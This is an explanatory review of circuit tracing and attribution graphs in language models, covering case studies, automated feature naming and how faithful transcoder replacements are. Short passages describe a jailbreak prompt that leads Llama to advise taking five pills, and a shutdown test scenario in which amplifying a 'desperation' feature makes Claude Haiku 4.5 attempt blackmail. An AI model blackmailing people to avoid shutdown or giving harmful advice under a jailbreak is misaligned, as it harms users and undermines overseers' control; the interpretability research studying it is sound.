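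Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) built *CLT-Forge* to make this training practical outside the large companies. They trained a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B, with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, in 17 hours on eight H100s. The model's activations for the 300 million tokens of training text would have taken up about 20 TB, so they compressed them to about 4 TB. The CLT can be loaded into circuit-tracer, and *CLT-Forge* also uses a language model to write a first description of each feature.

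## What has circuit tracing found inside language models?

Lindsey and colleagues used circuit tracing to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles tasks such as writing a rhyming couplet, adding two numbers and answering questions about people. They report the cases where they learned something from the graph, which were only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call these cases "existence proofs". Each is evidence that a mechanism operates on certain prompts, but not of how often the model uses it. The selection also favours mechanisms that the tool can detect. A mechanism that works mainly by changing where the model attends, for example, would barely show up in a graph.

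### Intermediate steps the model doesn't write down

On the Dallas prompt, the graph has a "Texas" branch and a "capital" branch that meet at "Austin", plus a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" that skips "Texas". The researchers tested the branches by suppressing one group of features at a time. Suppressing the "Dallas" features made the model name the capitals of other states, and suppressing the features for saying a capital made it output something other than a capital. Suppressing "capital" left the "Texas" features almost unchanged, so the branches are largely separate.

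In the most informative test, replacing the model's "Texas" features with "California" features changed its answer to "Sacramento". If the model had relied mainly on the shortcut, it would still have answered "Austin", because the prompt still said "Dallas". Swaps with other places also worked, but places that weren't US states required a stronger intervention. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places fit less naturally into the circuit.

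The two-step route also appears in models other than Claude, and without transcoders. Hanna and colleagues found it in Gemma-2 2B, and Arora and colleagues found it among the ordinary neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. But all three teams asked about state capitals, so their agreement is only weak evidence about other kinds of two-step question.

In a similar medical example, Lindsey and colleagues told the model about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right abdomen, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for it were active and promoted the answer. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested decreased appetite, a symptom of gallbladder disease, which was a weaker candidate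 in the original graph.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the first line of a couplet, *He saw a carrot and had to grab it*, and the model added *His hunger was like a starving rabbit*. They expected to find that the model, which produces one token at a time, wrote a sensible line and chose a rhyme only at the last word.

The graph for "rabbit" ran through features that were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. There, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" promoted features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", and these candidate features later promoted the final word.

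To test this, the researchers suppressed both candidates and added a "green" feature from another poem, changing one token position at a time. Only the change at the line break affected the last word. The planned word also influenced the middle of the line. "Rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a transition that suited "habit".

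The team then injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. In one poem the first line ended in "light", and the model had originally finished with "the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote *Upon the meadow's verdant green*, which makes sense but doesn't rhyme. In another poem, injecting "rabbit" produced a line ending in "hare", so the "rabbit" feature may represent the animal rather than the exact word.

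These experiments show that activating such features can control a line, but it is less clear how often the model plans by itself. The team found features for a planned word in about half the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word.

### Planning in other models

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses a stricter definition of planning. An internal representation counts as a plan only if it causes the model to produce a particular later word and also shapes the words leading up to it. For example, a model that is going to complete *Someone who handles financial records is* with "accountant" should write "an" first.

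In Qwen3 14B, the graph for this prompt contained "accountant" features that promoted "an". Setting such features to zero made the model worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five made it much better on the prompts it had got wrong. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions had similar features but chose "an" less reliably, and the two smallest versions always chose "a".

The same models planned much less when they wrote couplets. The larger ones rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme in advance. But the rhyme seldom influenced the rest of the line, unlike "rabbit" in Claude.

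In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for rhyme planning in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters, using simpler methods than circuit tracing. First they trained a linear probe, a basic classifier, to predict the rhyming word from the activations at the line break. In the largest model of each family, the probe did clearly better at the line break than at the first word of the new line.

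The researchers then copied the line-break activations from a prompt with a different rhyme into the original run. In Gemma 3 27B, up to 63% of the new lines switched to the other rhyme. In every other model almost none did, and the switch happened only when the researchers copied the activations at the rhyming word instead. These models had information about the rhyme at the line break but didn't use it, so the probe alone would have wrongly suggested that they did.

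*What's the plan?* (2026) reports a similar difference between two smaller models. Steering at the line break can change the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. A Gemma feature for words that rhyme with "night" tends to be active at the end of the first line and again at the line break. It is not active after the second line, when there is nothing left to rhyme. The matching Llama feature isn't active at either line break.

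Planning at the line break therefore seems to be uncommon in the open models tested so far. Size alone doesn't explain which models do it, since a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model does and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model doesn't.

### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95 to the prompt *calc: 36+59=*. To interpret the features involved, Lindsey and colleagues gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active. The attribution graph for the prompt has two main paths, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its last digit.

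| Step | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Read a number | "add something near 57" | "add something ending in 9" |
| Combine both numbers | "near 36 plus near 60" | "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" |
| Describe the sum | "near 92" | "ends in 5" |

The paths meet in features for 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The researchers call the features in the middle row lookup-table features, because they work like entries in a memorised addition table. The model needs this step because a feature can only add up its inputs and compare the total with a threshold. For the sum *a* + *b*, the total has the form h(a, b) = u(a) + v(b), where u and v are the contributions of the two numbers. It follows that

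h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

Suppose a single feature detected every sum equal to 5. Both terms on the left would have to be above the threshold. At least one term on the right would then be too, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model therefore can't get from the two numbers to a general "the sum is 5" feature in one step.

Interventions mostly confirmed that the paths are separate. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which is the right size but has the last digit of 9 + 9. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91 instead of the expected 92 (6 + 6 ends in 2).

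The model also uses these features outside arithmetic problems. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the lookup feature for 6 and 9 was active just before the year, 1995. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so a volume's year is its number plus 1959, and the model was in effect adding 36 and 59 again. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998.

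When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. They traced the answer in this conversation and found the same features as before. Their explanation is that the model learns to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add through a separate process that needn't match those explanations. The model gave its account after answering, so it shows poor self-description rather than misleading reasoning on the way to an answer. The team did find misleading reasoning of that kind when a user supplied a wrong hint in a maths problem.

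The graph may not be the best description of the addition either. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. Michael Hanna, Owen Lewis and Emmanuel Ameisen point out in the joint post introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath that attribution graphs don't seem to recover this structure. Transcoders are trained to produce accurate outputs but not to preserve the geometry of the model's activations, so they can break a smooth curve into many separate lookup features. Both accounts could be partly right, since a helix also encodes a number's size and last digit.

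### One concept in several languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three graphs, features for "small" and for antonyms led to features for "large", while separate features tracked the language and selected the right word for it. Of the 27 features the researchers labelled as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three pruned graphs, so the circuits were similar but not identical.

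The researchers changed each part of the circuit separately. Replacing the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt made the model give a synonym in the language of the prompt. Replacing the features for "small" with English features for "hot" produced the opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer. Since features found in English worked in French and Chinese, the model must share at least part of this computation between languages. However, the synonym features had to be set to about four times their normal activation before the answer changed.

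In a related experiment, Hanna and colleagues gave Gemma-2 2B a Spanish prompt about the sport that Michael Jordan plays. The model normally continued in Spanish with "baloncesto". When they suppressed the features for Spanish, it continued in English.

To see whether sharing extends beyond such short prompts, Lindsey and colleagues compared the features active on paragraphs and on their translations. For each pair, they divided the number of features active on both texts by the number active on at least one. The overlap was largest in the middle layers, while features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language. The overlap was larger in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts.

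English still has a special role. The shared features for "large" often have stronger direct connections to English words, while words in other languages depend more on output features specific to those languages. The graphs omit a crucial step because circuit tracing holds attention fixed, and the "antonym" features seem to turn "small" into "large" partly by changing where the model attends.

### Recognising a name

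If a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku responds that it's sorry but can't find a record of him. Without the usual chat format, the model completes a sentence about his sport with a guess, pickleball.

The graph suggests that the model declines to answer by default in a chat. Features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and the assistant excite a group of "can't answer" features, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group further. When the question is about Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppress the group, and the model says "basketball".

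Lindsey and colleagues tested this by activating the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin. The model then named an apparently random sport, in some cases chess. Suppressing the same features on the question about Jordan sometimes made the model respond as if it were unsure. But activating the "unfamiliar name" features wasn't enough to make it decline the question about Jordan. Most of the interventions also had to be very strong to have an effect. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

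The circuit may also explain some false answers. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them eventually made the model decline. It seems a familiar name can switch off the default refusal even when the model lacks the specific fact. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, the model replied that it couldn't name a paper.

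### Checking the method against a known circuit

In most of these cases, nobody knew the mechanism beforehand, but Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a test on a task whose mechanism researchers had already partly worked out by other means. Given *The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17*, GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien found neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones, and the boundary between the two shifts with the starting year.

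Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features and computed a graph for this one prompt. It then varied the starting year and measured how much each influential feature promoted every possible answer. Many of the features were relevant, and the one that contributed most to the answer "18" tends to be active just before the later years in passages full of dates, including one written in Roman numerals.

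But the circuit was messier than the one made of neurons. The same feature favours answers above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. One feature contributes only when the starting year is 11, like an entry in a table. Another, which is fairly influential, pushes towards smaller numbers, which is wrong for this task. A third promotes even answers after odd starting years, and is also active before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons".

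Part of the difference may arise because Goodfire selected its features using only one prompt, while the 2023 study combined results from many. Some of Goodfire's features may therefore be irrelevant to the general task. Goodfire also measured each feature's contribution separately, although features may together produce a boundary that none of them has alone. The experiment shows that circuit tracing can find relevant parts of a known mechanism without much manual work, but it is weaker evidence that the resulting graph divides the mechanism up correctly.

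Other groups have had similarly mixed results. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode report that they reproduced many of the original findings and that the graphs were generally sensible, in a post introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath and announced in *Interpretability Orgs, Assemble!* (Lin, 2025). The small open models they studied often had less interesting mechanisms than Claude 3.5 Haiku. In many graphs, error nodes were so common that the researchers couldn't follow the important paths. The graphs also don't explain why a model didn't do something else, such as decline a request.

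### Circuits that start from an image

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* applies the method to Gemma 3 4B. The model converts each image into 256 vectors and processes them alongside the text tokens. The image vectors are harder to interpret than words, so the researchers looked at which images activated a feature and which parts of those images the model attended to. Most features in the earlier layers dealt with either images or text. Features that combined the two appeared only from about layer 20 of 34.

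In one experiment, the researchers showed the model a picture of Mars with the text *This is the planet*. They suppressed the features for the appearance of Mars and activated features they had found with a picture of Earth. The later features and the output changed to match Earth. This resembles the swap of Texas for California, but it is weaker evidence because the team ran its interventions on a version of the model with transcoders in place of the MLPs. The experiment shows that the graph describes this modified version, but the original model may behave differently.

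The graphs also suggest why the model miscounts the fingers on a hand with six. Features for "hand" strongly promote "five", while visual features for the digit 6 are no more active than those for unrelated numbers. The model has features for counting objects in images, but the association between hands and five seems to outweigh them.

When the sum 1 + 2 appeared as an image, visual features for the numeral 3 became active in the middle layers. The researchers take this as a sign that the model does some of the arithmetic visually, but they say they have trouble telling features that carry out a calculation from features that only represent its result.

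## How do features get their human-readable names, and how good are the names?

The features in a newly computed attribution graph are identified only by numbers. A researcher or another language model gives them names such as "Texas" and "say Austin" after looking at when each feature is active and what it promotes. A wrong name can make the explanation wrong even if every edge in the graph is right.

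### Naming a feature by hand

For each feature, Ameisen and colleagues collected the passages on which it is most active and some on which it is only weakly active. They also listed the tokens that the feature directly promotes or suppresses.

This is usually enough for features near either end of the model. Early features tend to respond to particular words, so their passages have an obvious theme. Late features tend to promote particular words, so the list of promoted tokens supplies the name. Features in the middle layers are harder to name because they are more abstract and affect the output mostly through other features, so the researchers also look at their neighbours in the graph. For example, a feature with a vague set of passages might be named "Texas" because it gets most of its input from "Dallas" and feeds into "say Austin". But then the name isn't independent evidence that the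 path from Dallas to Austin runs through Texas.

Addition gave the researchers a rare chance to check their feature names, because they could plot each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums. They found numerous mistakes in the names they had chosen from passages alone. For example, they had taken a lookup feature for 6 and 9 to be a feature for sums ending in 5, because such sums tended to come next in the passages. They expect to name features less accurately for less orderly concepts, such as the many kinds of refusal, where no complete list of cases exists. Even so, they found imperfect names good enough to reveal a lot of structure in the graphs.

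### Features that are too narrow or have holes

Sometimes no feature matches the concept a researcher has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Each "say 'during'" feature was active on only some of the prompts, and the features became narrower as the transcoder grew, which researchers call feature splitting.

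In the related problem of feature absorption, a specific feature takes over cases that should belong to a general one. For example, the general feature might respond to every US city except New York and Los Angeles. The name "US cities" would fit nearly all its passages but fail on the two best-known cities. A smaller transcoder might split concepts less, but it would also capture less of what the model does.

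Supernodes partly make up for splitting, since a researcher can put all the "during" features in one group. Ameisen and colleagues generally wanted the members of a supernode to promote one another and to push later features in the same direction. They also accepted features with several meanings if one meaning was relevant. For example, their supernode for Michael Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. They didn't measure how coherent their groups were, and left readers to judge.

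### Scoring a name by what it predicts

A large transcoder has millions of features, too many for people to name. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI introduced a way to automate the work with language models. One model, the explainer, sees passages marked with a unit's activations and writes a description. Another, the simulator, sees only the description and some unmarked text, and predicts how active the unit will be on each token. The score is usually the Pearson correlation between the true activations s and the predictions p:

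r = Σ(s − s̄)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(s − s̄)² · Σ(p − p̄)²)

where s̄ and p̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

This invented example shows how forgiving the score can be. Suppose a feature has these activations on four words:

| Word | True activation | Predicted from "the word Texas" | Predicted from "Texas and its cities" |
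|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Houston | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Ohio | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| banana | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The broader description scores 0.99. The narrower one doesn't cover Houston but still scores 0.92, because the strongest activations dominate the correlation. A name fitted to the top examples can therefore score well and still fail on weaker ones.

A good description also doesn't prove that the model has learned the concept. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had run many tests without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points to similar results in AI, where several methods, including sparse autoencoders, give plausible explanations of networks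 with random weights. The paper argues that researchers should test each explanation against explicit alternatives. To test feature names this way, researchers could run the same naming pipeline on an untrained network and see whether the scores fall.

Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automated names but found human ones more reliable.

### Grouping and naming a whole graph automatically

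In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) present a system that creates and names supernodes automatically. They apply it to graphs of ordinary neurons, which they trace with the method from Arora and colleagues' earlier paper on neuron circuits. The system could also work with transcoder features.

The researchers argue that the usual evidence is too local. The passages that activate a neuron most show where it is active, and the tokens it promotes show its direct effect at that position, but its causes and effects may lie further away. In Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier position in the text.

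ADAG therefore describes each neuron by an attribution profile, which consists of two lists for each prompt. If m is the neuron's activation, xᵢ the vector for input token *i*, and yⱼ the logit of possible answer *j*, the entries are

input attribution = xᵢ · ∂m/∂xᵢ

output contribution = m × ∂yⱼ/∂m

The derivatives measure how much one quantity changes when another changes slightly, in a version of the model with its nonlinear parts frozen. The first list shows how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activity, and the second shows how much the neuron raised or lowered each likely answer. On the Dallas prompt, a "Texas" neuron might get most of its input from "Dallas" and raise "Austin".

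To group the neurons, ADAG compares their input lists and their output lists separately, using cosine similarity. It sets negative similarities to zero and combines the two results, a and c, as

similarity = 2ac / (a + c)

This formula, the harmonic mean, is high only if both similarities are high. Two neurons with an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1 get 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. Neurons that push the answers in opposite directions get 0. ADAG averages these values over prompts and sorts the neurons into groups, with the number of groups set by the researchers. With 16 groups on questions about state capitals, only 0.1% of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output. Three standard clustering methods put such pairs together 14% to 20% of the time.

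Language models then describe each group twice, once for its inputs and once for its outputs, and ADAG keeps the descriptions with the best simulator scores. For comparison, an expert described the eight groups that people had picked by hand for the Dallas prompt, and the simulator scored both sets of descriptions.

| Group | Input, expert | Input, model | Output, expert | Output, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
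| Dallas | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Texas | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| say Austin | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| state | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Average of all eight | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The model matched the expert on inputs and did better on outputs. The comparison could favour the model, though, because its figures are for the best of 20 descriptions, chosen by the same score, and because the judge was also a language model.

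On the Dallas prompt, ADAG's automatic groups had some of the effects their names suggest. The model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group named "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma", presumably the start of "Oklahoma City", to 22.1%. Switching off a group for the first token of a capital city made the model answer "Texas". Most of the other groups had little effect on their own.

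The team also applied ADAG to a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to give answers it should refuse. In the prompt, a user in a hurry complains about the model's "ridiculous" advice, has five pills left over from breakfast and can't remember which to take next. Llama sometimes recommends taking all five. The team traced about 150 variants of the prompt, sorted the neurons into 20 groups and changed one group at a time on the original prompt, generating 50 answers for each change. Without changes, 28% of the answers were harmful.

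| Name of group | Harmful answers with group off | Harmful answers with group doubled |
|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The group named "pills safety redirect" behaves as its name suggests, because switching it off removes a protection. Across the variants, the model also gave harmful answers less often when this group was more influential. But the last two names are misleading. Switching off "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful answers, when it should have made them more common if the group deflected dangerous requests. Switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" made harmful answers twice as common, although the name implies they should have become rarer. The researchers concluded that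 the group named for medication reminders mainly helps the model follow instructions in general.

### Other ways to annotate a graph

*Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) describes three other 2026 projects that tried to reduce the work of reading a graph. Patel and colleagues give existing feature descriptions to a language model, which sorts the features into supernodes. This is easy to run, but any error in the descriptions carries over into the supernodes, and earlier research found that such descriptions sometimes fail to predict the effect of an intervention. Birardi and Paulo test each feature on a small set of prompts about chosen concepts and use fixed rules to group those that respond alike, so they don't need written descriptions. Chen and colleagues first remove features that a behaviour doesn't depend on, so that fewer need names.

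Friedman and Song use their own method to look for features related to a particular fact. They edit the weights of Gemma-2 2B so that, for example, it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. They then compare the attribution graphs before and after the edit. Features that appear only after the edit are candidates for "Rome", and those that disappear are candidates for "Paris".

To test this choice of features, they switched on the top 5% of the new features in the unedited model. Across 24 edits, this typically raised the logit of the new answer by about 10, compared with 5.9 for an equal number of features chosen by their overall influence in the graph. The method was no better than choosing by influence at suppressing the old answer. The edit also made the transcoder less accurate on the edited fact, so some of the apparent changes may come from the transcoder rather than the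 model.

### What activates a feature and what the feature does

Two features can be active on the same kinds of text but have different effects. In Anthropic's May *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers asked a model for the colour of grass and found two active features that both seemed to mean "green". The passages that activated them most were similar, as were the tokens they promoted. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other changed nothing.

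The difference showed up in the later features that each one connects to. To find these, the researchers weighted connections by joint activity, as in *Circuit Tracing*, with a measure called target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

TWERA(i→j) = Vᵢⱼ × E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

Here Vᵢⱼ is the fixed part of the connection from feature *i* to feature *j*, aᵢ and aⱼ are their activations, and E is an average over a large sample of text.

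The feature that changed the answer was connected to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other was connected to features for hex codes, the six-character codes that represent colours on web pages, so the researchers tested it by asking the model for the hex value of green. Suppressing this feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature would change the answer to a given prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group using different sets of evidence. A score of 0 means that it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

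| Evidence about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Top passages | 0.457 |
| Top passages and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Top passages and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With the usual evidence, the model did barely better than guessing. Adding the later features helped only modestly. The researchers deliberately chose features that looked alike, so the scores don't measure how often an ordinary name is misleading. Ten groups is also a small sample, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the note as preliminary.

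The distinction can matter for safety. In one test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the test and refuses to take part. The researchers found several features related to desperation. Only one was connected to later features for acting on it, while the others were connected to features for discussing it. When the researchers amplified the features one at a time, only the one connected to acting on desperation led the model to attempt blackmail.

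A description of when a neuron is active can also miss what the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a Llama neuron that promotes the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention "John". The neuron appears to mix two unrelated topics when judged by what activates it, but its effect on the output is simply to promote that name.

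### Does anyone need learned features?

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders and transcoders because neurons seemed too hard to name. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues rated neurons and learned features from a small model for interpretability on a 14-point scale. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't guess what it represented, while the median feature scored 12. Ameisen and colleagues later found that transcoder features also did substantially better than neurons on two automated measures, even when the researchers ignored the neurons' weaker activations.

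In October 2026, Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the original case against neurons rested on mistakes. He re-examined InceptionV1, an early image model he had helped to study, which provided some of the best-known examples of neurons with several meanings. One neuron responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), citing a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now believes that it detected a V shape common to both. He also retrained the model with an improved architecture but the same size and training data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%.

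Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models. He treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as separate "poles", since a neuron can do different things in each. In Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In OpenAI's 2023 project, which he started, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable, but the models and measures differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

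He attributes many of the remaining odd combinations to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and adds related ones. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If the combinations usually arise this way, a researcher can make sense of them by finding the link between the meanings, whereas under superposition the meanings could be unrelated.

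The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before a researcher ignores it. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and these subjects could count as one broad topic or several. Cammarata calls the essay an informal working hypothesis and warns against reading too much into the number.

His colleagues tested names more directly in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They had AI agents experiment on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and write descriptions of them. A judge model used the descriptions to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time. This is a fairly easy test, since random text is rarely related to the neuron's topic. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong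 activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Agents could also use a description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a sample of ten billion tokens.

Tigges and colleagues found that neurons are easier to describe when they are strongly active, and that the model mostly relies on these strong activations. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's specialised sub-networks increased its prediction loss by only 2.9%. However, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that this result comes from a single model and leaves out a sub-network that is always on. Including that sub-network raises the share of neurons kept under the same rule from about 8% to 18%.

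The post also applies the 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models need more neurons, though these make up a smaller share of their total. The smallest Gemma 3 model needs about 14,000 neurons per token and the largest about 286,000. Even if every neuron had a perfect name, nobody could read that many names for every token, so researchers would still have to prune and group the neurons, as they do when building circuits from them.

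Other critics doubt that the essay changes much. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models probably use superposition in the residual stream, where there is more need to compress information, but not in their MLP neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If so, researchers could name MLP neurons directly but would still need learned features to read the residual stream.

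The available comparisons suggest that neurons are useful but don't replace trained tools. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they chose neurons for safety tasks based on the neurons' descriptions and outputs. These neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

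## Does the graph describe the model or only its stand-in?

An attribution graph exactly describes the local replacement model on the prompt being studied, but the original model could reach its answer in another way. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares the transcoder to a model organism in biology, from which scientists can learn about another species only to the extent that the two species are alike. Matching outputs can't establish that the replacement works like the original model, because different mechanisms can produce the same output. Interventions give better evidence, because researchers measure their effects in the original model.

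### How often the two models agree

Without error correction, even the replacement model with the largest CLT matched the 18-layer model's top next token on only 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues drew these prompts at random from ordinary text, but kept only those where the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. This excludes easy tokens, on which agreement would probably be higher. The test is also strict because an error in any layer can change the final token.

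*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a match of 98.7% for a replacement model of Qwen3-0.6B built from per-layer transcoders. That figure comes from prompts written for the study's own tasks, so it isn't comparable with the 50%. The paper concludes that poor transcoders can't explain why certain circuits were missing from this model's graphs. This conclusion seems too strong, since a transcoder can produce the right token through a different computation from the original model's.

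Lindsey and colleagues gained a satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts. That share doesn't measure accuracy either, because a graph can be accurate but too tangled to read, or easy to read but wrong.

### What the error nodes hide

An error node feeds into other nodes but has no inputs of its own, so tracing stops there. Ameisen and colleagues measure how much is lost this way with the completeness score, which they also use to judge pruning, and with a stricter replacement score. The replacement score counts only influence that can be traced all the way back to the prompt's tokens. Suppose the output and the two features before it each get 10% of their input from error nodes. Completeness is then 0.9, but the replacement score is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73.

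The 18-layer model completes the prompt *Examiner interviews are available via* with "telephone". The CLT graph for this prompt had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With per-layer transcoders, completeness was almost the same at 0.78, but the replacement score fell to 0.37.

Sometimes the error nodes hide the whole mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software, scrambling the spelling and capitals of the request, and the model refused. They looked for what had triggered the refusal features, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. Transcoders learn from typical text and reconstruct unusual text badly. This is a serious limitation for safety research, because many jailbreaks rely on unusual text.

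The graphs also omit inactive features, although a feature can matter because something has switched it off. For example, the "can't answer" features are inactive when the model answers a question about Michael Jordan. The researchers found them by comparing that prompt with the one about the unknown Michael Batkin. Without such a comparison, they would have had to search tens of millions of inactive features.

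The simplified diagrams in papers explain less than the full graphs, and Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much less. Earlier work on sparse autoencoders by Marks and colleagues gives some idea, since the circuits they interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026).

### Disturbing both models in the same way

Even a CLT with no reconstruction error on its training text might have learned a function that differs from the original model's on other inputs. Ameisen and colleagues therefore test mechanistic faithfulness, which is how closely the replacement model's responses to interventions match the original's.

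In one test, researchers switched off every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much each later feature changed in the original model. They compared these changes with the influence the graph assigned to each pair of features. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.72, so a feature with a lot of influence in the graph usually had a large effect in the model. But the comparison used absolute values, so it didn't check whether the effects went in the right direction.

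A broader test makes the same change to the original model and to the local replacement model, then compares what happens in later layers. Write u for the resulting change in the original's activations and v for the change in the replacement's. The two measures are

cosine similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

normalised error = ‖u − v‖² / ‖u‖²

One layer after the change, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised error about 0.4. If the two changes being compared have the same length, the error equals 2 × (1 − cosine similarity), which is also about 0.4. So the two figures measure much the same disagreement, an angle of about 37 degrees.

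The disagreement grows with each further layer. The directions diverge gradually, while the sizes can become extremely inaccurate, especially with larger CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation denominators are the cause. In the original model, normalisation rescales an unusually large activation, but a frozen denominator doesn't adjust to it.

These results look worse than the successful interventions in the case studies, but those were an easier test because the researchers usually changed whole groups of features and checked only the general direction of the result. They often needed multipliers well below zero to change the output, which suggests that the features captured only part of each mechanism.

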